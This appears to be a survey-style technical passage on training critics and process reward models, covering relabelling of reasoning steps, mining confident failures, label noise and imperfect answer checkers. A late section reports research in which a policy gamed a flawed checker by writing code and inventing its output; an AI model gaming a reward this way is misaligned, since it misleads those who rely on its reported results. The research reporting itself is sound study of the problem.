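*SCAN*'s advantage comes entirely from the two easier sets. Its critic finds more errors than the other critic on all four sets, but it also rejects more correct solutions, including about half of the correct solutions to the olympiad problems. Choosing training problems that the completer can solve gives cleaner labels, but it may leave the critic with too few examples of sound reasoning on hard problems.

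### Endings that repair the step

Reading the successful endings can also reduce false acceptances. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judging model to check whether a later step explicitly corrects the one being labelled. If so, the ending counts as a failure for that step, even though its final answer is right. For example, if two of eight endings from a step succeed, both by fixing its arithmetic, the step's label would change from "right" to "wrong".

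This task is narrower than judging whether a step is correct, and a general model with 7 billion parameters did it reasonably well. Xie and colleagues compared the labels with human labels from PRM800K. With one general-purpose completer, the check raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.69 and accuracy from 61% to 68%. With the mathematics model used to build their training set, accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%. Some of the remaining labelling errors probably occurred because the completer fixed a mistaken step by redoing the calculation without mentioning the first attempt.

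The check can't correct the label of a sound step if every attempt to finish from it fails, because there is no success to examine. A second stage is meant to handle these cases. A critic trains on the corrected labels and then scores every step in the training set. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. This stage runs for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

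Xie and colleagues justify this by arguing that little noise is left after the first stage, so when the critic strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the critic. This is doubtful, because they found that about three in ten of the corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones. The method still worked well on ProcessBench. The last two columns of the table are averages over ProcessBench's four sets of problems, calculated from the published results.

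| Training | F1 | First errors found | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation labels | 30.4 | 20% | 71% |
| With repaired steps relabelled | 44.3 | 35% | 72% |
| With three rounds of relabelling by the critic | 57.4 | 47% | 74% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in finding errors. The second stage was meant mainly to deal with correct steps that had been labelled "wrong", but the critic accepted only slightly more correct solutions afterwards, and on OlympiadBench it accepted slightly fewer.

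One test problem asks for the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The critic trained on ordinary labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final critic gave it 35.8. In another solution, the first critic gave a correct conversion from base 3 only 40.3. Relabelling the repaired steps was enough to raise this score to 90.6.

The critics also chose among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy with the first critic was 71.5%, below the 72.7% the model got by writing a single solution without random sampling. The final critic reached 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

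### Steps with only a few successes

A hard label is the same whether one ending from a step succeeded or all of them did. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the success counts to choose which solutions to train on. Their data consisted of 565,000 solutions to problems that involve images, with 16 endings from each step. The hard rule had marked only 3.6% of the steps as wrong.

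They treat r as unknown and use K to infer its distribution. If r follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b before any sampling, then after K successes in N endings it follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + K and b + N − K. They call a positive label unreliable if r is below some threshold, and prove that this becomes less likely as K rises. For example, suppose every value of r is equally likely at first, and the threshold is 0.25. The probability that r is below the threshold is 95% after one success in 16 endings, and about 1% after eight.

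The proof concerns r, not whether the step is correct. A low count means that the completer seldom succeeds from the step, which is true of both the repaired slip and the difficult olympiad step. Li and colleagues found signs that low-count steps include both kinds when they changed the hard rule. Counting steps with a single success as wrong lowered a critic's F1 from 65.1 to 64.3, and also counting those with two successes as wrong lowered it to 63.0. Labelling steps with few successes as correct is therefore doubtful, but labelling them as wrong is worse.

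They chose instead to train less on solutions that contain many such steps. Each solution gets the score

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) · R

where p is the share of its steps with the label "right" and R is the average success rate of those steps. The first factor favors solutions that contain both right and wrong steps, and the second favors trustworthy positives. A solution with 60% right steps and R = 0.5 scores 0.145. One in which every step is right and R = 0.9 scores only 0.045, because it contains no mistakes to learn from.

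One critic reached an F1 of 65.5 when trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the data, slightly above the 65.1 it reached when trained on all the data. Training it on a random tenth gave 62.9. A critic built on a different model needed a quarter of the data to match its full-data score.

Success counts deserve only part of the credit. The first critic was also trained on different quarters of the data:

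| Quarter of the data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.4 |
| Highest average success rate among right steps | 62.8 |
| Lowest average success rate | 64.2 |
| Solutions with both right and wrong steps first | 64.7 |
| Highest combined score | 65.5 |

Choosing solutions by reliable positives alone was worse than choosing at random, presumably because it favors easy solutions with few mistakes. Even the solutions with the lowest success rates, whose positive labels are the least reliable, beat the random quarter. About 12.6% of their steps were labeled wrong, compared with 3.6% in the random quarter, and these extra negatives seem to have helped more than the unreliable positives hurt.

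## Selecting the failures that looked right

Most of a policy's failures add very little to a critic's training, because the critic already gives them low scores. The failures that the critic scores highly should be more useful, and perhaps also those in which the policy was confident. Several groups therefore sort failures by confidence and train on those with the highest confidence.

### Why confident failures should teach most

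Under the cross-entropy loss, a wrong example pushes down the critic's raw score in proportion to the probability the critic assigns to its being right. A failure assigned a probability of 0.95 therefore pushes the score down 19 times as hard as one assigned 0.05.

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 failures, and the critic scores 950 of them at 0.05 and the other 50 at 0.95. The easy failures together exert a pull of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the 50 hard ones exert the same pull. Training only on the hard failures would therefore keep half of the total pull with a twentieth of the examples. Selection mainly reduces the number of examples needed, because the loss already favors hard failures and a critic trained on all 1,000 also learns from those 50. It matters most when labels or computing time are scarce.

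The effect on each of the critic's parameters is p times the sensitivity of s to that parameter. Even when p is large, training may therefore correct one odd example without changing the scores of similar ones.

Selection can distort a critic even when every label is correct. When a critic trained with cross-entropy can't tell a group of examples apart, its best score for them is the share that are right. If 80 of 100 similar taps are right, the ideal score is 0.8. A training set with all 20 failures but only 20 of the successes teaches the critic to score such taps at 0.5. If all scores fell equally, best-of-N would still pick the same tap, but a system that rejects everything below a fixed score would start rejecting good ones. A training set of selected failures therefore also needs right examples, preferably ones that look just as convincing.

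### Two selection procedures

One procedure uses the policy's confidence:

1. Sample many attempts at each task from the policy.
2. Find the failures with an automatic check.
3. Measure the policy's confidence in each failure, either from the probability it gave to that attempt or from how often it repeated the same wrong action or answer.
4. Keep the failures above some threshold, add right examples, and train the critic.

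The other uses the confidence of an earlier critic:

1. Train a first critic on unselected attempts.
2. Sample new attempts and find the failures with an automatic check.
3. Score the failures with the first critic.
4. Keep the highest-scoring ones, add right examples, and train a new critic.
5. If desired, repeat from step 2 with the new critic.

The two procedures can keep quite different failures. Suppose a policy proposes 100 taps on the sweater page, and these are the wrong ones:

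| Wrong tap | Times proposed | First critic's score | Total pull | Kept because of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart icon | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 | Policy's confidence |
| "Buy Now" under a striped sweater | 12 | 0.90 | 10.8 | Both |
| Wish-list button | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Critic's confidence |
| "Back" | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Neither |

Without selection, each kind of failure influences the critic in proportion to its frequency times its score. The policy's confidence measures only the frequency, and the critic's confidence measures only the score. Selecting by the critic's confidence therefore emphasizes the wish-list button, although it would turn up in only about 8% of best-of-8 choices. Both procedures find the striped sweater, the failure that most needs correcting.

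### Convincing wrong answers

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used the critic-based procedure to choose which mathematics solutions their paid labellers would read. They sampled many solutions to each problem, discarded those with the right final answer, and sent the labellers the remaining solutions that their current critic scored highest. They reasoned that the critic must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, whereas solutions with obvious errors would waste the labellers' time. They collected most of PRM800K this way, in ten rounds, and retrained the critic after each.

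As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions from these rounds ended in the right answer. The step labels were much less lopsided, with 74.1% of steps correct. An advantage of labeling steps is that even failed solutions provide many correct examples.

Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled test of the selection. They trained a small selecting critic on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then built training sets of different sizes. In each, 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. The large critic again replaced the labellers and labelled the steps, and the researchers trained new critics on the results.

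Lightman and colleagues estimated from the slopes of the trend lines that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The figure may not hold for human labellers, who could find convincing mistakes harder to label than obvious ones. The gain also seemed to shrink for the largest training set, which used 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers attributed this to a lack of diversity, since a selection that large uses up much of the pool.

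They then tried retraining the selecting critic as labels came in (step 5 above). The process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify. The resulting critics were no better, even though retraining should have helped, because a fixed critic keeps selecting mistakes that the new critics have already learned to reject. So the 2.6-fold gain comes from a single round of selection. They did not compare the ten rounds used to collect PRM800K with a version that skipped retraining.

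In this project, selection only decided what the labellers would read, and a wrong final answer didn't mean that every step was labelled wrong. Later projects have mostly dropped the labellers, so the automatic check that picks out a failure also supplies its label, and nobody reviews that label afterwards.

### Actions that the first critic chose

*GAIA*, from January 2026, applied a version of the critic-based procedure to phone agents. Wang and colleagues ran two agents, UI-TARS 1.0 and 1.5, on recorded screens from AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, a collection of tasks that span several apps. They labelled each action the agents proposed by comparing it with the recorded one. A tap counted as right if its distance from the recorded tap was within 14% of the screen's size, a swipe if it went in the same direction, and typed text if it matched after normalization. In a sample of 300 wrong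 actions, 64% were taps and 13% opened an app.

Wang and colleagues trained the first critic, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 270,300 of these actions, about half of them right. They then used it to pick the best of eight proposed actions as the agents worked on the training tasks, and labelled the resulting actions in the same way. A wrong action in this second batch had therefore usually scored higher than the other proposals.

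Wang and colleagues trained the second critic on the original data plus 81,500 of the new actions. They again balanced right and wrong actions, so only about 40,300 of the new ones were failures. Confident failures made up at most 11% of the critic's training data, so this is a mild test of the idea.

The table gives the share of steps on GUI-Odyssey's test tasks where the agent's action matched the recording.

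| Agent | No critic | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Doubao (closed version of UI-TARS 1.5) | 43.8% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.2% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 43.3% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 32.9% | 47.8% | 50.2% |

The first critic clearly helped. The gains were largest for the two agents whose actions it had trained on, which suggests that a critic works best on the kinds of mistakes in its training data. But Wang and colleagues also withheld the earlier screenshots that UI-TARS normally receives, and a weakened agent leaves more mistakes for a critic to correct.

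The second round added much less, about 1.3 points on average. On AndroidControl, when the agents received only the overall goal, it added 0.9 points on average and made one of the five agents slightly worse. When the agents also received an instruction for each step, three of the five did slightly worse with the second critic than with the first.

The critic's accuracy at judging single actions barely changed, from 83.19% to 83.56%, while the success of UI-TARS 1.5 rose by 2.4 points. Average accuracy may be the wrong measure here, because best-of-8 depends on the few wrong actions that outscore every right one, and those are the errors that the second batch should correct. Results from a third critic, which wrote out its reasoning, fit this explanation. It was only 70.82% accurate but still raised the same agent's success to 44.1%. The first critic was 12 points more accurate, yet the agent's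 success with it was only 3.7 points higher. The third critic's low accuracy is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because it trained on only 30,000 examples. The 2.4-point gain could also be partly luck, since each agent's proposals are random samples.

The more serious problem is that the second critic had 30% more training data than the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to difficult examples that expose the critic's blind spots. But they didn't train a critic on 81,500 additional actions chosen at random, so the extra data alone could explain the whole gain. Some of the critic's apparent mistakes may not be errors either. In their example of a hard case, the first critic favored tapping an on-screen Back icon, and this was labeled wrong only because the recording used the phone's Back command.

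*GAIA* also compares its critics with *UI-Genie*'s. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the agent, the first *GAIA* critic raised success on AndroidControl by 2.8 points and the second by 3.2, compared with 0.3 for *UI-Genie*'s critic. This comparison is close to meaningless because the agents started from different levels. The 0.3 points match the gain Xiao and colleagues reported for their own setup, where the agent started at 64.9%. The agent in *GAIA* started at 60.6% and reached only 63.8% with the better critic. A fair test would have both critics choose from the same proposals.

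### Searching for a critic's mistakes

Rather than wait for a policy to make a convincing mistake, researchers can use the critic's own scores to search for one. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this for critics of written responses. They start from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other, so the method isn't free of human labels, but it needs no new ones. Their method, called REFORM, has five steps:

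1. Train a reward model on the pairs with the same pairwise loss as PRISM, where r⁺ is now the score of the preferred response and r⁻ that of the rejected one.
2. Take the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss.
3. Write a new good response to each prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model trained on the human preferences proposes likely next tokens, and the method favors the one that most lowers the reward model's score. For a new bad response, use a language model trained on the reversed preferences and favor the tokens that most raise the score.
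4. Keep a new good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad response only if it scores above the original good one.
5. Pair each new response with the original of the opposite kind, add these pairs to the data, and train the reward model again from scratch.

REFORM starts with the pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss. Pathmanathan and Huang chose them because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The slope of the pairwise loss with respect to r⁻ is σ(r⁻ − r⁺), which is only 0.05 when the good response leads by 3. If the search finds a bad response that leads the good one by 1, the slope rises to 0.73, so a pair that had almost no effect on further training now has a strong one.

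The labels depend on the assumption that a model trained on good preferences keeps writing good responses even while the search steers it towards low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check this, and on average the search found fluent failures of the intended kind. It beat random changes and prompted rewrites at finding good responses that scored too low, but these simpler methods were about as effective at finding bad responses that scored too high, which are the closest equivalent of a confident failure. The search therefore has its smallest advantage on the kind of failure that matters most here.

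The tests of the retrained reward models used responses that another language model had altered by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy on these responses than ordinary reward models did, and their accuracy on unaltered responses stayed about the same. The search thus seems to correct mistakes that ordinary test data seldom reveal. But the altered responses were artificial, so the tests provide little evidence of how often a policy would make such mistakes on its own.

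### A comparison with random failures

A related study of policies includes the control missing from *GAIA*, and so shows whether selected failures are better training material than random ones. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, first circulated in December 2025, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train small models on pairs of right and wrong mathematics solutions. They trained the policy itself, not a critic.

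The selection depends on a program that compares each solution with a reference solution. It gives six error scores, from 0 to 1, and combines them into

wrongness = 0.25·answer + 0.20·logic + 0.15·(symbols + meaning + structure) + 0.10·order

In one of their examples, a man buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The wrong solution correctly finds the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8. It scores 1 for the answer, 0.41 for logic and very little for anything else, which makes its wrongness about 0.37.

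Lu and colleagues began with about 600,000 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed the garbled, flawless and hopeless solutions, which left about 280,000. From these they formed roughly 10,000 pairs in which the wrong solution had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear flaw in its structure or logic. For comparison, they trained the same models for the same number of steps on random pairs of right and wrong solutions.

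They repeated this with three starting models of 1.5 billion parameters. The selected pairs beat the random ones every time, by 2.4 to 3.0 points on MATH and by 1.6 to 3.0 points on GSM8K. The standard deviation across repeated runs was at most 0.7 points. Training on random pairs lowered MATH accuracy by about one point, while training on the selected pairs raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

This is good evidence that the full method works, but the experiment changed several things at once. The program also screened the right solutions, while the random pairs could include solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest that this noise explains the drop on MATH, so cleaner right solutions could account for part of the gain.

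The selected pairs also carried different weights in the loss, and the weights work against the stated aim. The paper describes a hard negative as a flawed solution in which the model is confident. But the raw weight is

w = wrongness + (1 − c) + perplexity/100

where c rises with the probability that the model gives to its final answer, and perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the solution as a whole. Take two solutions with a wrongness of 0.5 and a perplexity of 10. If the model gives the final answer a probability of 0.95, the formula produces a weight of 1.11. If the probability is 0.05, the weight is 1.55. A later smoothing step would shrink this difference to about 10% if the two were alone in a batch, so it probably did little harm. Still, the experiment supports training on near misses much more than it supports training on confident failures.

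### How often a policy repeats its mistakes

Selecting failures by the policy's confidence works only if that confidence can be measured and the policy is confident in enough of its failures. Token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the policy already computes them, but they are unreliable for agents. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested them with five models on customer-service and tool-use tasks. For one model on telecom tasks, the probability of each action, averaged over the run, predicted success with an AUC of 0.73. Using only the first action's probability gave 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Of the 240 combinations of measure, model and task set in their main comparison, 91 had an AUC below 0.5. A researcher who picks the wrong formula could collect the failures that the policy was least sure of.

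Asking the policy how confident it is may not work much better. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), three models' own confidence ratings predicted failure with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55. Agreement between repeated runs of the same task predicted failure better, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74, but this method multiplies the number of runs needed.

Agents are usually right when their runs agree. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that chose the same tools in the same order from run to run were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for less consistent ones. The failures worth selecting are the roughly 10% of cases in which the consistent agents were wrong.

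Mehta counted these exceptions on 200 questions that need several lookups, with ten runs per question. An agent counted as consistent on a question if its runs used at most two different sequences of actions. Depending on the model, the agent was consistent but its majority answer was wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Selecting by repetition would therefore discard most of Llama's failures but fewer than half of Claude's. It would also keep some correct answers, since about 30% of the consistent "errors" on the hardest questions were right answers in different words.

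In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan examined whether failed runs resemble one another. They ran each task once without random sampling and three more times with it. A language model then judged whether each of the three later runs had reached the same outcome as the first. On the customer-service tasks, 95% of pairs of successful runs matched, compared with 40% of pairs of failed runs. One small model failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four runs. Its sequences of actions were about as similar on those tasks as on tasks it sometimes solved.

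The 40% figure is less certain than the 95% one. Bouchard and Chauhan checked their judging model against the final state of the database, but this works only when at least one of the two runs succeeded, so it doesn't cover pairs of failed runs. If the figure is roughly right, agents repeat some failures, but most pairs of failed runs go wrong in different ways. In that case, a selection procedure can't assume that an agent that failed a task four times made the same mistake each time, and it has to compare the wrong actions themselves.

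How often mistakes recur also depends on the kind of task. *The Value of Being Wrong* (Zhao and Yu, October 2026) collected questions about images that a model got wrong by majority vote over several tries. In fine-grained classification, such as naming bird species, 94.2% of the model's errors on new images repeated a confusion already in the collection, with the same true species and the same wrong guess. With open-ended questions, only 3.0% of errors repeated exactly, although the wrong answers were still closer in meaning to the right ones than random answers were. For a phone agent, wrong taps may likewise recur more often than errors in typed text, because a screen offers a limited number of buttons.

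For each new question, Zhao and Yu took the model's first guess and looked up past errors in this collection with a similar wrong guess. They put those errors, with their correct answers, into the model's prompt as warnings. They did not train any model on the collection.

| Examples in the prompt | Bird species | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images only | 81.18% | 43.16% |
| Plus random past errors | 81.23% | 42.86% |
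| Plus past errors that match the first guess | 82.55% | 47.80% |

Past errors helped only when they matched the mistake the model was likely to make next. Other models' errors often worked nearly as well as the model's own, and sometimes slightly better.

Another of their tests separates the difficulty of an example from the variety it adds. They drew the similar bird images only from those the model had misclassified (the difficult images), and then only from those it had classified correctly (the easy ones). Accuracy was 80.3% with the difficult images and 46.1% with the easy ones. But the model had misclassified every image of 77 of the 200 species, so the easy set contained no examples of those species. For species with at least four images in both sets, accuracy was 92.4% with the easy images and 83.3% with the difficult ones.

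## How selection concentrates wrong labels, and what corrects them

When an automatic check labels a correct action "wrong", a good critic will probably still score it highly, so the action looks just like a confident failure. Selecting negatives by the critic's confidence therefore collects labelling errors along with real mistakes.

Suppose a check labels 1,000 actions as wrong, but 5% of them are correct. An earlier critic gives high scores to 80% of these correct actions and to 5% of the truly wrong ones. A second check then removes 70% of the mislabelled actions in the mined set, along with 10% of the genuine mistakes.

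| Set of negatives | In fact correct | Truly wrong | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| High-scoring only | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| After the second check | 12 | 42.75 | 22% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. The odds that a negative is mislabelled start at 1 to 19. Mining multiplies them by 80/5, or 16, and the second check multiplies them by 30/90, or one third. To bring the share of mislabelled negatives back to 5%, a second check that loses 10% of the genuine mistakes would have to catch 94% of the mislabelled actions.

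A better critic increases the share of wrong labels in the mined set. If it gave high scores to 90% of the correct actions and only 2% of the wrong ones, 70% of the mined set would be mislabelled, because fewer genuine mistakes would be left to find.

Even without selection, the loss gives wrong labels some extra weight, because it pulls hardest on high-scoring negatives. If the high scores are 0.95 and the rest are 0.05, the 50 mislabelled actions account for about 30% of the total pull in the full set. Mining raises that share to 46%.

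The best measurements of this effect come from text retrieval, where a model learns to find passages that answer a query. The training data usually mark only one or two relevant passages per query, and the hard negatives are unmarked passages that a model ranks highly. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) points out that a high rank also makes a passage more likely to be relevant. *RocketQA* (2020) reports that about 70% of the top-ranked unmarked passages in a manual check covering 100 questions were relevant or close to it.

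*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for relevant passages among the mined negatives of MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with about 25 negatives each. The models found at least one relevant passage for 56% of the queries according to the paper's text, or 67% according to its table. Most of the affected queries had only one or two, so the share of individual negatives that were mislabelled was much lower.

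### Where the false labels come from

A check that compares actions with a recording rejects valid alternatives, such as the tap on a Back icon in *GAIA*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this tap does the same thing as the recorded Back command. So when their second critic preferred the recorded action, it may have learned only a convention of the dataset.

Answer keys have the same weakness. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a model's supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems. A critic's training set could easily use such answers as negatives. Of the first 20 they read, 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, and used a program and GPT-5 to check the supposed errors against these longer lists. This removed 16.4% of the set. Incomplete answer keys affected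 9.0% of the set, and the rest of the removed answers were correct but in a form the original check had not recognised.

Xu and colleagues found an even higher rate in *TinyV*, where 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. Their other results show that these errors cluster. In one collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct. When they trained policies on 5,000 difficult problems, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. By the end of training, it had wrongly rejected at least one attempt on roughly half of the problems.

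If the critic in the worked example mined a set with Zhu and Kang's error rate, 76% of the negatives it selected would be mislabelled. With Xu and colleagues' rate, 91% would be. The critic's own rates are invented, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the problem grows.

A checker's verdicts also depend heavily on how researchers configure it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. One checker also accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

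Continuation labelling also wrongly rejects sound steps when the completer can't finish from them. An average over all samples, such as the 81.4% agreement reported for VisCritic's error types, can't show how many errors are among the samples a critic scores highly.

### Random flips and persistent errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the output looks like.

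Random errors distort a critic's scores but keep them in the right order. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a right action gets the label "wrong", and ρ₀ the chance that a wrong action gets the label "right". If a share η of some similar actions are truly right, the critic's ideal score for them is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)η

With ρ₁ = 0.2 and ρ₀ = 0.05, actions that are right 90% of the time score 0.725 and those that are right 30% of the time score 0.275. Best-of-N would still pick from the better group, but a cutoff at 0.5 would now reject actions that are right less than 60% of the time.

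More data brings the scores closer to these values, so randomly flipped labels partly average out. They average out less reliably when a large critic trains on a small dataset many times, because it can memorise the flipped labels.

Persistent errors don't average out. If the check rejects every tap on a Back icon, the score that best fits the labels for those taps is 0, and more examples will push the critic's scores closer to 0. A critic trained on the checker that accepts off-by-one answers would learn to score 10,001 as highly as the correct answer, 10,000.

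### What loss correction assumes

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to train on randomly flipped labels as if they were clean, provided that one knows ρ₁ and ρ₀. Let ℓ₁ be the loss for an example if its label is "right", and ℓ₀ the loss if its label is "wrong". Their correction, in the form given by *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) but with different symbols, replaces these with

ℓ₁′ = [(1 − ρ₀)ℓ₁ − ρ₁ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

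ℓ₀′ = [(1 − ρ₁)ℓ₀ − ρ₀ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Suppose the check never accepts a wrong action but rejects 20% of right ones. Then ℓ₀′ = ℓ₀ and ℓ₁′ = 1.25ℓ₁ − 0.25ℓ₀. Out of every five right actions, four are labelled correctly and one is not. The four correct labels contribute 5ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ and the wrong one contributes ℓ₀, so the total is 5ℓ₁, the same as five correct labels would have given.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the correction to any number of classes and notes that the corrected loss can be negative. This can be a problem with cross-entropy because the subtracted term grows without limit as the critic's probability approaches 1. A critic that has memorised its positives can then keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in them.

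Another approach, learning from positive and unlabelled data, doesn't call the remaining examples wrong in the first place. The recorded taps count as right, and all other taps form an unlabelled mixture. As *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) explains, the method needs the share of right examples, π, instead of an error rate. If π is the share in the unlabelled mixture, the expected loss on that mixture is

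π · (average of ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ over known right taps) + (average of ℓ₀ over unlabelled taps)

The first term cancels the penalty that the second term wrongly puts on correct taps in the mixture. This works only if the known correct taps resemble the unlabelled correct ones. That is doubtful for recordings, because a person who always taps "Buy Now" provides no examples of tapping "Add to Cart".

Mining breaks the assumption that error rates are constant within each class. It keeps the mislabelled actions that score highly and drops the others, so the chance that a correct action in the training set is mislabelled depends on what the action looks like. For the same reason, the mined negatives are no longer a random sample of the unlabelled taps. In the worked example, π rises from 5% to 46%.

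Measuring the error rate again after mining would correct the average, but the rate would still vary between kinds of action. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats this more general case. The correction then requires the error rate for each example, and knowing those rates would make the correction largely unnecessary.

### Experiments with noisy and leaky rewards

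Several groups tested imperfect checkers in 2026, but they used the verdicts to reward a policy, so their results are only indirect evidence about critics. A policy chooses its own outputs and can learn to avoid or exploit a checker's errors, whereas a critic is trained to fit whatever labels it gets.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained policies to write short programs and randomly flipped the test results, with new flips each time a problem came up. In the main experiment, they flipped the results for all of a problem's attempts together. At a flip rate of 20%, the policy ended within 1 point of one trained on clean results, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly 3 points. At 30%, it ended about 2 points behind.

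Flipping whole groups is an unusually mild form of error. The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group, so flipping the whole group reverses every comparison. With a flip rate of p, the average signal is therefore 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60% of it at p = 0.2. At a flip rate of 10%, flipping whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while flipping each test result separately lowered it to 0.854. Plesner and colleagues state that none of these experiments models a checker's persistent blind spots.

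Egashira and colleagues added deliberate errors to a perfect checker of decimal arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers that used a common mathematical format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid the format. False acceptances were more dangerous. When the checker accepted anything that contained "Certainly", the policy's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. The policy had learned to write code and make up the code's output.

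Persistent false rejections are probably worse for a critic than these results suggest. A policy can switch to another format and keep learning, but a critic trained on the same verdicts learns that the format is wrong and will reject good answers from any policy that uses it.

The reverse may be true of some natural false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small model on 250 programming tasks using their original tests, about three per task, which accept the same wrong programs every time. A second version trained with about 105 other tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but the two versions finished 0.2 points apart on held-out tasks. Wrong programs that passed were no more common late in training than at the start, so the policy apparently didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. A critic trained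 on these runs would still have received each wrong program that passed as a positive example.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the larger set. Only 47.6% were actually wrong. Relabeling a critic's data with a stricter test suite is therefore unsafe, because it would replace many false acceptances with false rejections. However, running both sets of tests on 16 sample programs per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).

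Zhu and Kang studied the errors most like those in a mined set. They trained a policy with an answer key made entirely of a model's own mistakes. Its accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH was 9 points lower than with the correct key. With half of the key wrong, five modified training methods, including one based on loss correction, did about as well as the ordinary method and remained more than 3 points below training with a correct key. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss correction failed even with the true error rate. It assumes that errors are independent of the question, but these errors depended on it.

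### Filtering the mined negatives

The remedy that takes the least work is to discard mined negatives that score too high. *NV-Embed* (2024) describes a common version from text retrieval, which keeps a negative only if its score is below 95% of the known relevant passage's score. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) uses the same threshold. The best value varies, and in *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) it was 90%.

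With a critic, a ceiling can discard the failures that mining is meant to find. If the critic scores the right tap on the sweater page at 0.92, the ceiling is 0.874, which would remove "Buy Now" under the striped sweater, scored at 0.90 in the earlier example. Thakur and colleagues object that the rule assumes mislabelled negatives always score above the ceiling, although scores vary widely between examples.

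A second model can check each negative instead. *RocketQA* uses a slower, more accurate model to rescore the mined passages and keeps only those that this model confidently rejects. *Condenser* (2021) reports that this takes thousands of times as much computation as the mining. It also reports that a stronger retrieval model improved when trained on unfiltered hard negatives, whereas *RocketQA*'s model got much worse without the filter. Some models evidently train well despite wrong labels, or mine negatives with fewer of them.

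To keep overhead low, Xu and colleagues trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, TinyV, to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Using it in reinforcement learning added 6% overhead. One policy's average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, but nearly all of the gain came from a test they built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported.

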